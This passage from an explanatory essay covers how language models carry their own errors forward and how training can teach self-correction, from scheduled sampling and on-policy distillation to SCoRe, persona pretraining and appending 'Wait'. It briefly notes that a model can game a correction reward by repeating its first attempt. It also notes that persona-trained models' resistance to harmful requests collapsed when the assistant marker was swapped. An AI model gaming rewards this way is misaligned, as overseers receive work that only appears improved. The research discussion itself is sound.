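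Ye and colleagues also used LoRA to train a model on corrections after error-free pretraining. This failed, while Tsui's LoRA training worked, probably because Llama's pretraining text included some self-corrections and the error-free text had none. If so, Tsui's 5,306 examples made an existing ability more likely to appear, and a model without that ability would need much more training.

### Scheduled sampling

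Bengio and colleagues proposed the earliest remedy for exposure bias, scheduled sampling, in 2015. Before each prediction in training, the program randomly chooses whether to give the network the document's real previous token or the network's own prediction of that token. At first nearly all the tokens are real, and the share of predicted tokens rises during training. The target is always the document's next token.

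Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher, objected later that year that this procedure aims at the wrong goal. Even with unlimited data, the network that scores best under it is not the one that matches the documents. A small example shows why. Suppose half of all documents read "A A" and the other half "B B". A network that has learnt them properly writes the same letter twice. Now let it read its own first letter during training. That letter is a random draw unrelated to the document, so after its own "A" the right answer is "A" half the time and "B" half the time. If the network reads the real letter with probability ε and its own otherwise, the best prediction for a second "A" after an "A" is

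P(A | A) = ε + (1 − ε)/2

When ε = 0.5, a quarter of the generated documents contradict themselves. When ε = 0, the second letter does not depend on the first.

The same happens in prose. Suppose a document reads "9677 is prime, because it has no divisors except 1 and itself", and scheduled sampling replaces "prime" with the network's own token, "composite". The target is still "because it has no divisors", so the network learns to write an explanation that fits the original document but contradicts the altered sentence. Scheduled sampling would reduce the pressure to be consistent, but only by making the network rely less on earlier text in general, and users need a model to stay consistent with what it got right.

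### An expert who continues from the learner's mistake

Ross and colleagues offered a better remedy, called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), for programs that learn from an expert. The program acts on its own, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached. The program adds these answers to its training data, retrains on everything, and repeats. Huszár's objection does not apply, because the expert has seen what the program did and can give an answer that fits.

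Few developers could pay an expert to respond to every prefix a language model writes. On-policy distillation replaces the expert with another model. The student writes an answer, a teacher model computes next-token probabilities at every position in it, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes the method as a response to the mismatch between fixed demonstrations and the text a model is given in use. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes exposure bias to older distillation methods that use fixed teacher-written text. The technique was common by 2026. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4, MiMo-V2 and GLM-5 all used it.

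### A teacher that also follows the text

A teacher model learnt from much the same documents as the student, so it too tends to continue whatever it reads. Jiang and colleagues use the term "prefix failure" for cases where the student has taken a wrong path that it can't complete correctly without backtracking. In these cases, they write, the teacher's probabilities split between continuing the wrong argument "for sequence consistency" and turning back with a word such as "Wait" or "Actually".

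Suppose the teacher gives 60% to continuing and 40% to "Wait", while the student gives 98% and 2%. Training can measure the gap in two directions:

forward: Σ T log(T/S)    reverse: Σ S log(S/T)

Here T and S are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and the sums run over the possible next tokens. In the forward version, "Wait" contributes 0.4 × log(0.4/0.02), or 1.20 nats, and continuing contributes −0.29. In the reverse version, continuing contributes 0.48 and "Wait" contributes −0.06. The forward measure therefore pushes the student strongly toward a word it almost never uses, which can make training unstable, while the reverse measure mostly penalizes continuing down the wrong path. Both reach zero only when the student matches the teacher, so at best the student learns to retract 40% of the time, as its teacher does.

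Another difficulty is that the student's answer stays fixed while the teacher evaluates it. If the student has written "9677 = 13 × 745, so it is composite and", the teacher may favour "Wait" after the factorisation, again after "composite" and again after "and". But "Wait" is never added to the answer, so the student isn't taught what should follow it, namely that 13 × 745 is 9685. Jiang and colleagues show that what the student is taught overlaps with what it would need to learn for a full recovery only in the first step. Reweighting individual tokens doesn't change this, because the tokens still come from the failed answer.

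*Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists unreliable guidance on student-written text among three ways on-policy distillation fails. Its fix is to compare teacher and student only on tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability. Together with some smaller changes, this raised performance by 19.8% over the standard version. In *Pass the Baton* (2026), the teacher briefly takes over the writing when it favours a correction and the student does not. Jiang and colleagues have the teacher rewrite the student's whole answer, then train the student on the rewritten version.

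Their experiments let us compare training on the model's own text with training on other text. The averages below cover five sets of competition maths problems, for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a separate, larger teacher.

| Method | Text the model trained on | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 33.3% |
| Fine-tuning | Reference solutions | 34.3% |
| On-policy distillation | Its own answers, with the teacher's probabilities | 35.8% |
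| Reinforcement learning | Its own answers, with a reward for right ones | 37.1% |
| Rewriting by the teacher | Its own answers after the teacher rewrote them | 37.9% |

Training on the model's own answers beat training on reference solutions, as exposure bias predicts, but only by 1.5 to 2.9 points. Part of that gap may come from the reference solutions differing in style and length from what the model would write. The best method used answers that the teacher had corrected, so it taught the student to avoid mistakes more than to recover from them. No test in this comparison measured how often a model took back a false claim.

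The choice of teacher also matters. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that a stronger teacher sometimes failed to improve a student at all, even though a weaker teacher succeeded, and concludes that teacher and student need similar patterns of reasoning. On-policy training is also still subject to the worst-case limit that Rohatgi and colleagues proved for token-by-token objectives.

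### A teacher that knows the answer

One form of on-policy distillation is close to a controlled experiment, because it changes what the teacher favours while the student still trains on its own text. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 1.7B, a reasoning model, with a larger teacher that saw only the problem, and separately with the same teacher when it also saw a full worked solution.

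| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Average accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 3.85 |
| Teacher saw the problem | 39.2% | 3.79 |
| Teacher saw the problem and the solution | 35.0% | 2.54 |

The teacher with the solution gave very low probabilities to words that signal doubt. In one answer that was heading for the right result, it gave the student's "but" a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student had. A pause to reconsider looks improbable when the solution is given, and the student learnt to pause less.

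Kaur and colleagues found a similar pattern when the model acted as its own teacher, again with the solution in view. All five reasoning models they trained this way lost accuracy, by between 0.8 and 6.4 percentage points. The losses were smaller when the teacher saw only the final answer. They appeared when the models could write up to about 38,000 tokens. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, which leaves less room to reconsider, the trained models did as well as before or better.

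This counts against the simplest form of the exposure-bias remedy, because the student practised on its own mistakes in both cases but improved only when the teacher did not discourage it from reconsidering. Kaur and colleagues do not claim that the loss of "wait" and "but" caused the loss of accuracy. The differences for a single model on three tests of 30 problems each are also modest. Even under the uninformed teacher, accuracy fell slightly on one of the three tests.

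In *Steering the Teacher* (October 2026), Chen, Liu and colleagues found a partial fix. They kept the solution in the teacher's context but adjusted the teacher's internal state along two directions while it scored the student's text. One adjustment encouraged reconsideration, and the other discouraged references to the solution, which had led students to cite a document they could not see. The student trained on the adjusted probabilities and needed no adjustment itself. It was more accurate than a student trained with ordinary self-distillation and reconsidered about as often as the original model.

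### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning has produced the models that recover best from errors in their own turn. It trains the model on its own answers, and the rewarded answers include many in which the model catches a mistake. Its success is therefore consistent with both exposure bias and the coherent-document explanation.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Aviral Kumar and colleagues, 2025) introduces SCoRe, which trains self-correction directly. The model attempts a problem, receives a general instruction to look for errors, and tries again. Rewarding only right answers is not enough, because a model can earn that reward by making its first attempt as good as possible and then repeating it. SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. The first stage rewards the second attempt while keeping the first attempt close to what the model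 wrote before training. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one.

Kumar and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on recorded corrections, with poor results. The model learnt either to correct mistakes unlike the ones it was now making or to leave its first attempt almost unchanged. This is the best evidence here that the source of the mistakes matters. Tsui's models met planted errors that were easy to fix, whereas SCoRe's model had to find its own errors in hard problems, and a model tends to rate its own errors as plausible. The instruction to look again also opens a new user turn, which by itself makes correction easier.

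The four combinations of source and content can be set side by side:

| Who wrote the training text | Corrections rare or discouraged | Corrections frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Another writer | Ordinary fine-tuning: large blind spot | Reasoning models' examples: blind spot 76.0% smaller in Llama |
| The model itself | Teacher with the solution: fewer corrections, lower accuracy | Reinforcement learning: small blind spot in reasoning models |

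The results differ more between columns than between rows, which suggests that the content of the training text matters more than its source. But the entries come from different models and tests, and accuracy on competition problems is only a rough measure of willingness to retract. Nobody has trained one model in all four ways and given each version the same false claims.

### Training a more candid character

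On the persona view, developers might get further by changing the character the model plays than by adding corrections one at a time. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* tries to build the Assistant's character during pretraining. The researchers inserted a short comment into each of about 51 million documents, roughly a tenth of the training set. A language model wrote the comments in the first person, following a written set of values, and a special assistant marker preceded each one. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 300,000 conversations in which an assistant with the same values answered users.

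The models had up to 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. Those trained on the comments from the start of pretraining followed the written values more closely than those trained without the comments, and chose the risky option less often in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. The difference on the dilemmas was about 2 percentage points at a smaller scale and 18 at the larger one. The models trained on the comments also resisted attempts to talk them into harmful answers. Adding the comments only near the end of pretraining worked at least as well for this.

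The advantage on the dilemmas appeared only when the fine-tuning conversations matched the character from pretraining, a link the researchers call persona binding. When they replaced the assistant marker with another at test time, the models' resistance to harmful requests collapsed, but their choices in the dilemmas barely changed. Further training on chemistry texts weakened both the resistance and the advantage on the dilemmas, and mixing in a small amount of safety data restored them.

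One result from the study is encouraging for the persona view. When the researchers removed every example that cited a particular rule from fine-tuning, models that had seen the rule in pretraining still cited it at 21% of the usual rate, while a model trained without the comments never did. So a trait can pass from pretraining into the Assistant even when fine-tuning does not show it. Candour about mistakes might carry over in the same way.

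However, the researchers measured values, risky choices and resistance to harmful requests, not whether the models took back their own false claims. These comments may not teach models to do that, because each one judges a passage that someone else wrote, after a marker for a new speaker. Under the coherent-document explanation, this teaches a model to disagree with other people, which models already do fairly well. To teach a model to admit its own errors, the character would have to say something false, notice, and take it back in the same turn.

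The other persona remedy needs no training. A developer can move the model's answer out of the Assistant's turn and present it as the user's, or pass it to a second model as input, as Tsui suggests for multi-agent systems. The first arrangement nearly removed the bias in GPT-5's ratings of its own code, but small models using it fixed few of the errors they had left uncorrected. It also encourages the model to defer to the user, and the extra model call takes time and money.

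### Reasoning before answering

In their 2023 study, Zhang and colleagues tried the simplest way to delay commitment, adding "Let's think step by step" to each question so that the models usually reasoned before they said yes or no. Without the instruction, GPT-4 had answered more than 80% of all the questions wrongly. With it, the models made no errors on the senator questions, and their error rates fell to 10% or less on the prime number questions and 30% or less on the flight questions.

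Every explanation can account for this, because a model with more steps to work in makes fewer first errors. The remaining errors are more informative, because 94.9% of GPT-4's wrong answers included a claim that it would reject in a new session. ChatGPT's rate was similarly high. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that a traveller had three options from a city that had only two, then built its route on the flight that did not exist. Delaying the answer moved the first commitment from "No" to an intermediate step, and the later steps stayed consistent with that step instead. Some right answers also rested on invalid reasoning.

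Zhang and colleagues considered changing how the program picks tokens. Restricting the choice to the most likely tokens can't help, because it makes an immediate "Yes" or "No" even more probable. Beam search might help, because it keeps several candidate answers and compares the probability of each whole text. Suppose a model is asked whether a prime number is prime, and gives "No" a probability of 52% and "Yes" 47%. After "No" it has to invent factors, and any particular pair might have a probability of 5%, while a stock sentence after "Yes" might have 60%. The "No" answer then scores 0.52 × 0.05, or 0.026, and the "Yes" answer scores 0.47 × 0.6, or about 0.28, so beam search would choose the right answer. They could not test this because OpenAI's interface did not offer beam search.

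They also suggested fine-tuning on examples that give a wrong solution, then a phrase such as "Sorry, that was incorrect", then the right solution. Two years later, Tsui used reasoning datasets that contain a looser version of such examples.

### Adding the word "Wait"

Tsui's fix was to append "Wait" after the planted error in the model's own turn and let the model continue. Averaged over his 14 models, the blind spot shrank by 89.3%, more than with fine-tuning.

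| Text after the error | SCLI5 | GSM8K-SC | PRM800K-SC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Nothing, but the error is in the user's turn | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

(The figures are the share of right answers.)

DeepSeek-V3 reached the right answer 90.2% of the time with "Wait" and 56.7% without it. The higher figure is close to the 90.8% of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. So these models could already correct the errors but needed something to trigger the correction.

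In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, "Wait" hardly moved the internal state along the direction that marks whose turn the text is in. Its average shift was equivalent to a push of strength 0.09 in Llama and 0.01 in Qwen, while the most effective pushes had strengths of 3 to 5. "Wait" therefore seems to work by a different mechanism from relabelling. Tsui suggests that the models learned in pretraining what usually follows such a word.

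The author-mixture formula can be used to estimate the effect of that suggestion. In the earlier example of careful and careless authors, the chance of a retraction after "not prime" was 2.9%. Suppose that every retraction opens with "Wait", and that 1% of the authors who stand by the claim also write "Wait" for some other reason. After "Wait", the chance of a retraction is 0.029 / (0.029 + 0.0097), or 75%. The model is as consistent with its context as before, but the context now includes a word that people mostly write when they are about to change their minds.

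By the same reasoning, adding "Wait" can also spoil right answers. Suppose 0.5% of authors who rightly wrote "prime" then mistakenly take it back, starting with "Wait", and 1% of the rest write "Wait" for other reasons. Adding the word then raises the chance of abandoning a right answer to 33%. If it were added to every answer, it would repair about 7 wrong answers in a hundred and spoil about 30 right ones, so the predictor in the example would go from being right 90.5% of the time to 67%. These rates are invented, and we can't tell from Tsui's results how often the word would lead a real model to abandon a correct answer, because he appended it only after errors. A developer who uses the trick needs some independent sign that an answer is wrong, or a model that can reconsider and then keep its original answer.

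### Leaving earlier replies out

Developers can also remove the model's earlier replies from its context. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real conversations with four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2. A GPT-5 judge compared replies written with the full history to replies written with parts of it missing. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full history, or better. Keeping only the user's messages lowered quality a little, and keeping only the latest message lowered it a lot.

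Huang and colleagues had a model look for cases where GPT-5.2 had wrongly carried something over from an earlier reply. It found them in 104 of 729 turns (14.3%). GPT-5.2 had stuck to an earlier approach against the user's new instruction in 39 of these turns, reused wrong code in 30, and repeated a false fact in 27. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies in these three groups with unrelated text of the same length, all of these problems disappeared. This rules out length alone as the cause, but it is weaker evidence about why the content matters, since a model can't repeat a false fact that is no longer in its context.

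One reply in that test fits the persona view. GPT-5.2 apologised for the "garbage" in its earlier replies, as though it had written the unrelated text in the Assistant's turns.

Leaving out the model's earlier replies removes context that the user relies on. In one conversation, the user asked for references and then wrote that the second one was not working. Without its earlier list, a model cannot identify which reference the user means. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to decide at each turn whether to keep the earlier replies. It preserved over 99% of the performance of the full history but still used 87% of the tokens. A summary uses fewer tokens, but if it includes the false claim, the model will read the claim again.
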